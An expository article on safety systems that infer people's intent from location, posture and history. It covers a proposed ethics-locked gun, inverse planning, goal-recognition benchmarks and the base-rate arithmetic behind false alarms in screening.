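# Inferring a Person's Intent from Location, Posture and History in Safety Systems

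## What a safety gate does when it judges a person's purpose

A safety gate is a mechanism that allows, limits, blocks or reports an action according to a judgement of its risk. Many gates don't consider intent, which is what a person is trying to bring about. A metal detector, for example, reacts to metal regardless of who carries it or why. Other gates are designed to estimate intent. No instrument measures intent directly, so these gates infer it from sensor context, which is the set of signals a system has about a person's situation, such as location, posture, images and past behaviour. Police forces, airports, schools and developers of AI assistants have all tried some form of this inference.

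### A gun that locks itself

One of the most explicit designs exists only as a proposal. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes software that reasons about ethics and disables a gun when firing it would be wrong. The three computer scientists, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, call this a "blue-sky" idea. They write out their reasoning in formal logic, so a reader can see exactly where it depends on a judgement of purpose.

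The example is the shooting in El Paso, Texas, on 3 August 2019, in which a gunman at a Walmart killed 23 people and injured 22, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to 90 Federal Hate Crimes and Firearms Violations*. The prosecutor said the man parked at 10:37 a.m., put on shooting earmuffs, took a semi-automatic rifle from the trunk and killed two people in the car park before moving on to a girls' soccer team holding a fundraiser (El Paso Matters, 2023).

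Bringsjord and colleagues imagine that morning with the guard in place. The AI "knows" that the rifle is in the car, and what anyone may use it for and where. In the car park, the AI locks the rifle if anyone tries to fire it or even position it for use. It has meanwhile notified the Texas Rangers. If the man carries on with a knife, the Rangers may shoot him. Their own guns have the same kind of guard but stay operative.

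An earlier version, in a newspaper opinion piece by Bringsjord, put the lock sooner. As the blog post *Smarter guns for dumber gun control* (2019) summarises it, the rifle would register that it was approaching a Walmart by car and lock itself there and then, on location alone. (A press notice on Newswise presented Bringsjord's idea as a limit on the targets a gun may fire at, which is a different design.)

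The 2021 paper supports the story with two simulations. Both use ShadowProver, an automated theorem prover (a program that searches for a proof of a statement from given premises). The ethical premise is that killing a person ends any chance they have of reaching their goals. In the first simulation, the prover derives from this premise that the gunman must not fire. It finds no exception under the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects, so the gun locks. In the second simulation, a shot kills the gunman and saves four members of law enforcement. The prover shows that the doctrine permits the shot, so the gun stays usable. On an Apple laptop, the first proof took less than a second and the second took three seconds.

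The doctrine, as the paper states it, permits an action on five conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its net benefit exceeds some positive amount.
- The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not the means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not have had to act at all.

The paper's formal version omits the last condition because that condition requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances, which is hard to automate.

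Once the prover has derived that firing is forbidden, the gun stays locked unless a second proof succeeds. Someone can therefore fire in self-defence only if the machine already has the facts that make it self-defence. In the Walmart story, the AI simply "rules out" self-defence.

### What the simulations take as given

Both proofs depend on statements about people's minds. The central definition is a predicate, Prev(x, y, g, a, t), which holds when x prevents y from achieving goal g by doing a at time t. It requires that x does a and knows that y wants g and intends to achieve it, that y intends some action that will lead to g unless x interferes, and that doing a will block g. In the Walmart case, x is presumably the gunman and y someone in the car park. So before the prover can start, somebody has to specify what the gunman knows, what his victim wants and what the gunman is about to do.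 In the simulations, the researchers supply this information as formulae.

The double-effect test also depends on what the person firing intends. An officer who shoots the gunman in order to save four colleagues passes, but one who fires the same shot at the same moment out of hatred, meaning above all to see the man dead, fails. A sensor on the gun probably could not distinguish the two cases.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They write that a weapon-guarding AI must be able to come to know or believe, about any human at any time, what the human intends and whether the action is forbidden or permissible. They do not say how a camera, a position fix or a motion sensor would reveal the human's intentions.

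Four years before that list, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) automated the same doctrine in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* and tested it on trolley problems, thought experiments about sacrificing one person to save several. Their program approved switching a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person and spare two, but rejected pushing a person in front of it. They wrote that checking any other machine this way requires access to its intentions at all times, which they called the "gray box requirement". They said a complete black box, which takes in percepts and puts out actions, would be "impossible to verify", and that asking it to state its intentions would help only if it reported them honestly.

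Engineers can meet this requirement for a machine by building a planner with an explicit goal that anyone may inspect. The 2021 list applies the two items of the 2017 requirement to a human instead. Engineers can't build a person that way, and under the earlier paper's classification the person holding the gun is a black box. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also noted that their formalisation had no mechanism for handling uncertainty. That gap is tolerable in a trolley problem, where the story fixes all the facts, but it matters much more in a car park, where the facts are uncertain.

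Publicity for the proposal ignored this gap. ExpertFile's *Could Smarter Guns Be the Key To Stopping Mass Shootings* (2021), a notice promoting Bringsjord as an expert, said the simulations showed that AI can "perceive a human's intent and environment" in 2.3 seconds. The paper gives different times, which are for completing proofs, and neither simulation involves perception. The Next Web's *Researchers propose 'ethically correct AI' for smart guns* (2021) also described an AI trained to recognise the intent behind an action, but conceded that it takes "a leap of faith" to think such an AI could tell a home invasion from domestic violence. In both cases an adult may be standing in a hallway at night, pointing a gun at another adult, so location and posture cannot always distinguish them.

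The paper answers four objections. One is that the idea is a pipe dream, and the paper responds that Bringsjord and others have worked on logic-based machine ethics for well over 15 years and now have fast provers. That is evidence about the reasoning half of the system. The other half would probably need machine learning, which Bringsjord and colleagues say they would welcome if someone could combine it with transparent ethical theories. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) still called a unified architecture of that kind "an open challenge".

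Another objection is that the AI only needs to follow the law, since mass shootings are already illegal. The reply is that the same formalism can run on law alone, but local laws may differ greatly from standard Western ethics, and the AI should act correctly in those places too.

The paper also considers guns from "outlaw" manufacturers, which would have no AI inside. Its example is the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, in which the killers used smuggled rifles. It argues that the AI need not be in the weapon, because an AI in a "sensor-rich city" could perceive the attackers in transit and obstruct them. This makes intent harder to infer. An AI inside a rifle has at least one certain fact, that someone is holding a rifle, whereas a city-wide AI has to pick out a few travellers among millions and work out what they mean to do on arrival.

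The last objection is that hackers would strip the AI out. The paper proposes building the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, but grants that this challenge is "very real" and needs longer discussion. It omits further objections for lack of space. Of the four it answers, none involves the AI being wrong about what a person intends.

### From signal to outcome

Gates that judge purpose share a common chain, whatever technique they use: signal, score, threshold, response, outcome.

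A signal is anything the sensors register, such as a rifle in a moving car, the car stopping at a Walmart, or the barrel coming up. The system uses the signals to compute a score, which is a number or grade for how likely a harmful purpose is. The threshold is the score above which the gate acts, and the response is the action it takes. Responses vary widely in severity. The Walmart story contains two, a report to the Texas Rangers and a locked rifle. The report goes out first, when the AI has the least evidence. The outcome is what happens to the people involved afterward.

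The gate's response can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. If the rifle locks and the man drives home, nobody learns whether he would have fired. The ground truth needed to check the system's judgement is then missing for exactly the cases in which the gate acted.

The two gun simulations have no score or threshold, because a statement either is or is not among the prover's premises. Later in 2021, the same researchers considered conflicting signals in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021). They imagine a NATO squad that must decide whether to destroy an old hospital building. According to intelligence, terrorists inside are preparing an attack on civilians. An "adjudicator" program gathers reports from several machines and must decide whether the people inside are planning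 an attack and whether any civilians are present.

A high-altitude drone detects nobody. A low-altitude drone has a software bug and reports that someone is both inside and not inside. A soldier's wall-penetrating radar then detects two people near a desk who seem to be assembling a weapon, and the radar system infers that they are planning an attack and are therefore not civilians. The squad patches the low-altitude drone and sends it back. It sees through a window that the two are civilians and that the supposed weapon is a car engine.

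The score here is a grade of belief from 1 (weakest) to 4. The adjudicator's belief that the strike fails the doctrine's test of net benefit starts at 3, falls to 2 after the faulty report and to 1 after the radar report, then returns to 3 after the last flight. The program therefore does not approve the strike. If the squad had stopped after the radar report, the only obstacle to the strike would have been a belief of grade 1.

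Other things being equal, the adjudicator rates one proposition as more reasonable than another if more of the machines report it as true. This is close to a head count, which by itself doesn't account for the strength of the evidence. Two blurred figures at a desk are weak evidence of a plot, while a clear view through a window is strong evidence against one, so the adjudicator also needs a measure of how much each signal is worth.

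### Intent, act, capability and identity

The radar reading was right that two people were near a desk with a heavy object between them. It went wrong when the system inferred a false purpose. Much of the confusion about such gates comes from treating evidence of something else as evidence of intent.

The same act can serve opposite purposes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, one to spare the human and the other because it has learned to like killing dogs and was looking for the chance. An observer at the roadside sees no difference. Their paper also separates intent from desire. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but few rational people intend to, because they know it is out of reach. By the same reasoning, a person can wish somebody dead without intending to do anything about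 it.

Capability is what a person is able to do. The *Appendix E Glossary*, which draws on documents of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, defines it as "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective". A rifle and ammunition in the trunk show capability, even when the driver is a hunter on the way home. *Intent*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". It also gives a second definition, from an oil-industry security standard, as the course of action that a threat means to follow. A sensor may pick up some of the traces that a course of action leaves in purchases, routes and timing, but a state of mind may leave none.

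Identity, meaning who the person is, is the only property in the group that guns on the market already check. Biometric Update's *US' first biometric gun to reach buyers this month* reported in March 2024 that Biofire, a Colorado start-up, was about to ship a handgun that recognises up to five authorised users by fingerprint and face. Such a gun can stop a thief or a child from firing it, but not an owner who plans a massacre, because the owner passes the check. The law review article *Technologies of Violence* explains that the weapon itself reveals little about a person's purpose because criminals and people who want to defend themselves both choose guns for their effectiveness.

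### Counting a gate's errors

A gate that either flags a case or lets it through can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people take guarded rifles out of their cars in car parks 200 times, and that in 20 of those cases the person means to shoot someone innocent. (The real share would be far smaller.) Suppose the gate flags 16 of those 20 cases and 18 of the other 180.

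| | Harmful intent | No harmful intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate flags | 16 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 34 |
| Gate lets through | 4 (false negatives) | 162 (true negatives) | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Five measures follow from the table.

- The base rate is the share of all observed cases in which the harmful intent is really present: 20 of 200, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the system flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
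- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags: 18 of 180, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful: 16 of 34, or about 47%.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a signal is if the intent is harmful than if it is harmless. For the flag this is 80% divided by 10%, which is 8.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the 16 true positives as the numerator. A seller who says the gate catches 80% of attackers is quoting sensitivity, which is 16 out of the 20 attackers. The 34 people whose rifles locked will want to know the positive predictive value, which is 16 out of 34, or about 47%, because it shows that the gate was wrong about slightly more than half of them.

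Bayes' rule connects these measures. Write H for harmful intent and E for the evidence, here the flag. The probability of H given E is P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability of harmless intent given E is P(E|not H) × P(not H) / P(E). Divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of harmful intent before the signal arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. In the car parks, the prior odds are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 8 gives posterior odds of 8 to 9. This is a probability of 8/17, or about 47%, which equals the positive predictive value.

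The odds form is useful because it separates the strength of the signal, given by the likelihood ratio, from the base rate where the gate is installed, given by the prior odds. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the same flag would leave the probability of harmful intent below 1%. The odds form also shows how strong a signal has to be. If the prior odds are 1 to 9, the likelihood ratio must exceed 9 to make harmful intent more likely than not.

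The absence of a flag lowers the probability of harmful intent from 10% to about 2.4%, which corresponds to the 4 attackers among the 166 people the gate let through. This is because the gate leaves 20% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones unflagged, a likelihood ratio of about 0.22.

A system can combine several signals by multiplying the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. If a second sensor adds a signal with a ratio of 3, the odds rise from 8:9 to 24:9, a probability of about 73%. This holds only if the signals are independent of each other given the person's intent. Two sensors that both respond to the same raised barrel do not meet that condition. The second adds almost no information, so its true ratio given the first is close to 1, and a designer who still multiplies by 3 counts the same fact twice.

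The gun simulations include none of this arithmetic because they treat facts about people's minds as premises, and premises in these proofs have no probabilities. If someone gave such a prover the 34 flags in the table as facts about what each person intended, it would derive the lock-out in all 34 cases, including the 18 in which the person meant no harm.

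## How a purpose is inferred from behaviour

Bringsjord and colleagues gave their prover the gunman's intention as a formula. A gate in a real car park would have to estimate it from what the man does. Psychologists and computer scientists have a method for this called inverse planning. It searches for the goal that best explains a person's actions, assuming that people pursue their goals in a roughly sensible way. The method is called inverse because ordinary planning starts from a goal and searches for actions that reach it.

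### Planning in reverse

The method has three steps:

1. List the goals the person might have, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, predict how a roughly rational person would act, and from this work out how probable the observed actions are.
3. Multiply each goal's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that goal, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

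Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write this as one application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

"Roughly rational" here means that the person usually, but not always, picks the move on the shortest route to the goal. The parameter β sets how consistently they do this. A detour is strong evidence against any goal that doesn't require it when β is high, but weak evidence when β is low, because people then often wander whatever their goal.

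Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The volunteers watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. When the animation paused, they rated how likely each destination was. In some mazes the dot had to go around a solid wall to reach either A or B, and the volunteers rated the two about equally until it had passed the wall. In other mazes a gap in the wall gave a short cut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's most recent moves suited both equally well.

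The best version of the model correlated with the volunteers' ratings at 0.97. In a second experiment, where volunteers saw a longer path and judged what the dot had been heading for earlier, the correlation was 0.95. A crude rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards also scored highly, at 0.96 and 0.91. The model and the rule made similar predictions in most of the mazes.

The third experiment separated them much more clearly, and it bears on how a gate might use a person's history. Volunteers saw up to four of a dot's past journeys and predicted its next one from a new starting point. When the dot kept making a detour through the same square from different starting points, they concluded that it meant to visit that square. The same detour from several directions is probably not chance, though a single one may be. A version of the model that allows for intermediate stops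 had a correlation of 0.96 with the volunteers' predictions. The correlation was 0.54 for the last-move rule, extended to this task, and about zero for a version of the model with one fixed destination.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, so they would be just as high if the model and the observers made the same mistakes. The version of the model in which goals can change did best in the first two experiments, and the version with intermediate stops did best in the third. So the designer of a gate has to decide beforehand whether a sudden turn means a change of mind, an errand or noise.

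Recent work has shifted from modelling moving dots to modelling moving bodies. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) model people who stack blocks and cross obstacle courses, and measure the effort of a movement by its kinetic energy. Their model matched human judgements more closely than OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0 did.

### Reading likelihoods from costs

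Inverse planning needs the probability of the observed actions under every goal. Many earlier systems looked it up in a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, calculate it from costs instead. For each goal G, a standard planning program runs twice. One run finds the cheapest way to reach G that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the cheapest way that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

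P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

Actions that are far out of the way for G make Δ large, so G predicts them badly.

Their example is a walker on a grid with six possible destinations, A to F. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. After six steps, the shortest route to A that follows the observed path has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, while the shortest route that doesn't follow it has length about 8.1. Δ is therefore about 3.2 for A, but only about 0.8 for C. With β set to 1 for illustration, the observed path has a probability of about 4% if the destination is A and 30% if it is C, a likelihood ratio of about 7.6 in favour of C.

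The walker was going to E by an inefficient route. A, B and C led the ranking until step 3, and C and D led it after step 7. E ranked first only after step 11, so a gate that had to act at step 7 would have acted on the wrong goal.

Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on simulated computer intrusions with 15 possible goals on average. Given 10% of a hacker's actions, the program always ranked the true goal first or tied for first, with an average of 1.8 goals in first place. Every goal was some combination of attacks, so the test measured only whether the program could tell one attack from another. It included no ordinary administrators whose work might resemble an attack. The simulated hackers also followed the most efficient plans, and the program treated all goals as equally likely at the start. That assumption would be absurd for a gate that has to tell gunmen from shoppers, because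 almost everyone who passes through is a shopper.

### When two purposes predict the same behaviour

While the dot goes around the solid wall, A and B predict its moves equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the odds don't change.

Recording more actions doesn't help a system infer a person's purpose if each action is equally likely under every purpose being considered. Suppose that a shopper and a gunman, both driving to the same Walmart, are equally likely to take the main road, signal at the turning and look for a parking space. Each such action multiplies the odds that the driver is a gunman by 1, so recording a hundred of them leaves the odds unchanged. The system may become almost certain that the driver is going to the Walmart rather than the petrol station next door, but it will be no more certain of the driver's purpose.

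A related problem is that a program can only compare the goals on its list. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour. Because the third step makes the probabilities sum to 1, a missing goal's share goes to the listed ones. In Bringsjord and colleagues' hospital story, two people bent over a heavy object were repairing a car engine. If the list has "assembling a weapon" but not "repairing an engine", the program will probably rate assembling a weapon as the most likely goal.

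Bayesian approaches depend on hand-written goal lists, which *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes as a limitation. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard tests usually skip the work of finding the alternatives, which people have to do before they can reason about them. Language models now do parts of this inference. In the robot system of *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model generates plausible human actions under each candidate goal and compares them with the real ones. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output likely goals and their probabilities directly, because the full calculation can be intractable when the possibilities are infinite. Such a model could well add innocent explanations that a programmer would have forgotten, but it can't distinguish between two explanations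 that predict the same behaviour.

### Behaviour does not fix what a person wants

Even with unlimited observation, a system has to assume something about how people turn wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person as a reward function R, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

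"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, which is a formal description of what a person wants. This is because the observer also doesn't know the person's planner, the process that turns wants into actions, and one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. The result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so extra cameras wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

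Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function (what the person wants) and the planner (how they act on it). By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing at all and just behaves this way. Another is that they want exactly what they do at every moment and do it perfectly. Simplicity also can't determine the direction of a preference, because reversing both the reward function and the planner describes a person who wants the opposite and always acts against their own wants, and this description predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

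A realistic account of a person, with their particular biases, is probably longer than any of these, though this is a conjecture. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is short.

The purpose inferred from behaviour depends partly on how competent the observer assumes people to be. A man who tries the locked door of an office at night and walks away could be a competent employee who has remembered that his key is at home, or an incompetent burglar. Inverse planning typically assumes that mistakes are random, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that human mistakes are systematic and that repeated ones distort the inference. For example, someone who is lost on the way to a bus stop may circle a building three times. Circling is a much more efficient way to inspect the building than to reach the bus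 stop, so a model with a high β, which assumes that people make few mistakes, will favour the explanation that the person is inspecting it.

People constantly judge each other's purposes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as sensible behaviour that do not come from observation alone. A gate also needs such assumptions, and they may not fit everyone it monitors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

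### A person who knows how the gate works

Unlike the dots in the maze, someone who knows that a gate is monitoring them has a reason to hide where they are going, and may take a longer route to look harmless. If a dot heading for B had gone around the wall, the volunteers would have judged A the more likely goal.

Imitation weakens a signal even if only some attackers try it. The car-park gate's flag, for example, has a likelihood ratio of 8. If half the attackers learn to behave like everybody else, the flag goes up for only 10% of that half, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 45% and the ratio falls to 4.5. If all the attackers learn to do this, the ratio is 1. The absence of a flag also becomes less reassuring. When half the attackers imitate, the likelihood ratio for no flag rises from about 0.22 to about 0.61.

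*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) uses the planning term "landmark" for an action that every plan for reaching a given goal must include. Landmarks are harder to fake than other actions because nobody pursuing the goal can leave them out. Someone who means to shoot a stranger has to pick up the rifle, but so does a hunter, so this landmark is a poor test of purpose. The useful landmarks are those that the harmful goal requires and the harmless ones don't, such as pointing the rifle at a stranger. These tend to come late, when the gate has little time left to act.

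### Cues that arrive together

A gate rarely depends on one cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system in a shopping district is designed to detect burglars from three cues: being there after midnight, being in the service alley behind the shops, and carrying a bag of tools. Each cue is present for 50% of burglars and 5% of other people, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the three ratios to get 1,000 is justified only if the cues are independent of each other, both among burglars and among other people.

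But the cues are not independent if the harmless people include night repair workers, whose job puts them in the alley after midnight with tools. The table keeps each cue at 50% and 5% and varies only how often the three occur together. The last column assumes that one person in 10,000 is a burglar.

| How the cues occur | Burglars with all three | Others with all three | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of burglar |
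|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in both groups | 12.5% | 0.0125% | 1,000 | 9% |
| As above, but 1 in 1,000 others is a night repair worker | 12.5% | 0.11% | about 112 | 1.1% |
| As above, but 1 in 100 others is a night repair worker | 12.5% | 1.0% | about 12 | 0.12% |
| Always together in both groups | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, the three cues carry the same information, so the ratio stays at 10. The middle rows are more worrying for a designer because a very small group of harmless people removes most of the apparent evidence. One repair worker per thousand people cuts the ratio by almost nine-tenths.

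Dependence can also raise the ratio. If the cues always occurred together among burglars but were independent among everyone else, the ratio would be 4,000.

The general rule is to multiply the likelihood ratio for the time by the ratio for the place given the time, and then by the ratio for the object given both. Inverse planning does this automatically for movements along a path, since it calculates the probability of each move given the goal and the person's current position. It doesn't do this for time, place and object, so the designer needs data on harmless people who show all three cues at once, and such people are rare in most datasets.

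### Where the method works

Inverse planning works best when there are few possible goals and many observations, detours take substantial extra effort, and the goals soon become visible. In the example of the wall with a gap, going around was informative only because it wasted effort for anyone who wanted B. Tests of current models provide evidence about the other conditions.

Gusmão and colleagues gave language models a list of candidate goals and part of an agent's actions in four standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the model ranked highest. They compared the models with a conventional program that counts how many of each goal's landmarks have already occurred.

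| | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with 50% | Correct with 100% | Goals tied for first at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 |

More observations helped most of the recognisers a great deal. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, gained almost nothing from seeing the whole plan, which suggests that it relied on what people generally do in such situations and largely ignored what this agent did. GPT-OSS-20B led when shown 10% of the actions, but it named nearly five goals at a time, which made it easier to include the right one. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model when the experiments ran, named too few goals on the hardest problem, which involves robots at a dock. With 30% of the actions, it named an average of 1.4 of about seven goals and included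 the right one 24% of the time. Random picks would have included it about 19% of the time. The prompt asked for scores before any explanation, which may have held the models back.

The number of candidate goals matters as much. On the one problem with two candidates, GPT-4o's answer always included the true goal, even when it was given only 10% of the actions. But at that point it named 1.9 goals on average, so it was usually naming both instead of choosing one.

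Research on smart glasses has found similar results. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, had 348 participants act out everyday scenes, such as sorting recycling, while wearing cameras. Given four similar options, human raters picked the wearer's goal 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to name the goal without options, the best produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. A gate in a public place is closer to the second test, because it has no short list of options that is certain to include the right one. Its task is also harder because it includes cases with no goal to find, whereas every recording in the dataset contains one. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that a system that also had to decide when to act would need many more examples in which it should do nothing.

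The remaining condition is that the goal soon becomes visible, but a safety gate can't wait for that. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,014 short steps from wearable-camera videos of cooking, repairs and similar work, with each clip stopped just before its outcome. Models had to say what the person was trying to do, why, and what would come next. The best of 15 models scored 55 out of 100. On a smaller set of 320 steps, people scored 70.7, about 17 points above the best model. People saw more than one reasonable next action in a third of cases. Four of the models scored about 8 points higher on the immediate goal when they could see the outcome.

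Those four models also made poor use of the past. Adding the previous 15 seconds of video lowered the scores of three of them, and three did better with only the final frame than with the whole clip. So these models don't infer goals the way inverse planning describes, by reweighting them step by step. In the smart-glasses tests, information about a wearer's habits helped somewhat, but most of the history was irrelevant and smaller models had trouble ignoring it.

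When observation isn't enough to infer a person's goal, a system can also ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that asks the cook a question when the expected information is worth the interruption. When it sees pasta go into the pot, it asks whether the sauce should be red or white. The cook wants the robot to know and has no reason to lie, but a man carrying a rifle across a car park might have one.

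## Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Inverse planning supplies the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, but the rule also requires a base rate, which is usually very low for the threats that safety gates are meant to stop. If it is low enough, nearly all of a gate's alarms are false, even when the gate is very good at telling harmful people from harmless ones.

### From base rate to positive predictive value

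Suppose a gate judges n cases. Write π for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and q for the false positive rate. The gate then raises nπs true alarms and n(1 − π)q false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and n cancels:

PPV = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

When the threat is rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so the share of alarms that are true depends on how q compares with sπ. If q is 1,000 times as large as sπ, about one alarm in 1,000 is true. Even a false positive rate of 1% is 1,000 times as large as a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

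Suppose a gate screens 1,000,000 uses of a system, such as a weapon or an AI assistant, and 10 of those uses are malicious. Its sensitivity is 99% and its false positive rate is 1%.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate flags | 9.9 | 9,999.9 | 10,009.8 |
| Gate lets through | 0.1 | 989,990.1 | 989,990.2 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

There are about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so the PPV is 9.9 / 10,009.8, or about 0.1%. The flag is informative, with a likelihood ratio of 99, and raises the probability of malice from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. But a flagged person is still almost certainly harmless.

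Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV only from 0.099% to 0.100%. A substantially higher PPV requires a lower false positive rate, q. For a PPV of 50%, true and false alarms must be equally common, so q(1 − π) = sπ. This gives q = 0.99 × 10 / 999,990, or about 1 in 100,000.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million uses | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
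| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is also hard to verify. A tester would need about 300,000 harmless test cases without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that level. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the gate gets right, doesn't help either. A gate that never flagged anyone would be right 99.999% of the time, compared with 99% for the gate in the example.

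### Intruders, spies and hijackers

Computer security met this problem early, because intrusion detectors read logs in which almost every line is harmless. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the case of a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches 70% of them. At 1 in 1,000, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. (Axelsson counts ten records as one event here, so there are 100,000 events a day.)

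He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. A low PPV is therefore a security problem as well as a burden on innocent people, because officers who distrust an alarm may ignore it when the threat is real.

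Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few of the best came close to the required rate. He couldn't check the largest evaluation because US export restrictions meant he couldn't get the data. He also acknowledged that he had assumed his base rate, because figures on real intrusions were hard to get.

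The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies the same reasoning to people. Its best-known table shows what would happen if 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, were given a test more accurate than any real polygraph is likely to be. On one setting, the test catches 8 spies and fails 1,598 loyal employees. On a stricter setting, it fails only 39 loyal employees, which raises the PPV from 0.5% to about 5%, but it catches only 2 spies.

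The base rate affects this trade-off far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. The National Research Council shows this with a somewhat less accurate test that catches half the liars. If police give the test to a group of suspects and half are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. If an agency gives it to its staff and one in 1,000 is a spy, 0.4% of those who fail are lying. So a detective who has seen the polygraph work well in criminal cases has little reason to expect it to work as well in staff screening.

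Passing the test is also weak evidence of innocence. On the stricter setting, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.1% of everyone tested. Yet the National Research Council found that officials in several federal agencies widely believed a pass "cleared" a person of suspicion.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government considered searching the whole population's records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued against this in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They cite the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a 99% accurate search for the 19 hijackers among almost 300 million people would flag about 3 million.

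They also doubt that anyone could build a search that accurate. Banks can learn what card fraud looks like from thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks come once or twice every few years, and each is different. They argue that looking for anything unusual would be no better, because everyone is unusual in some way and a terrorist can try to act normally. Applying Bayes' rule would therefore mean combining a tiny base rate with unknown likelihoods.

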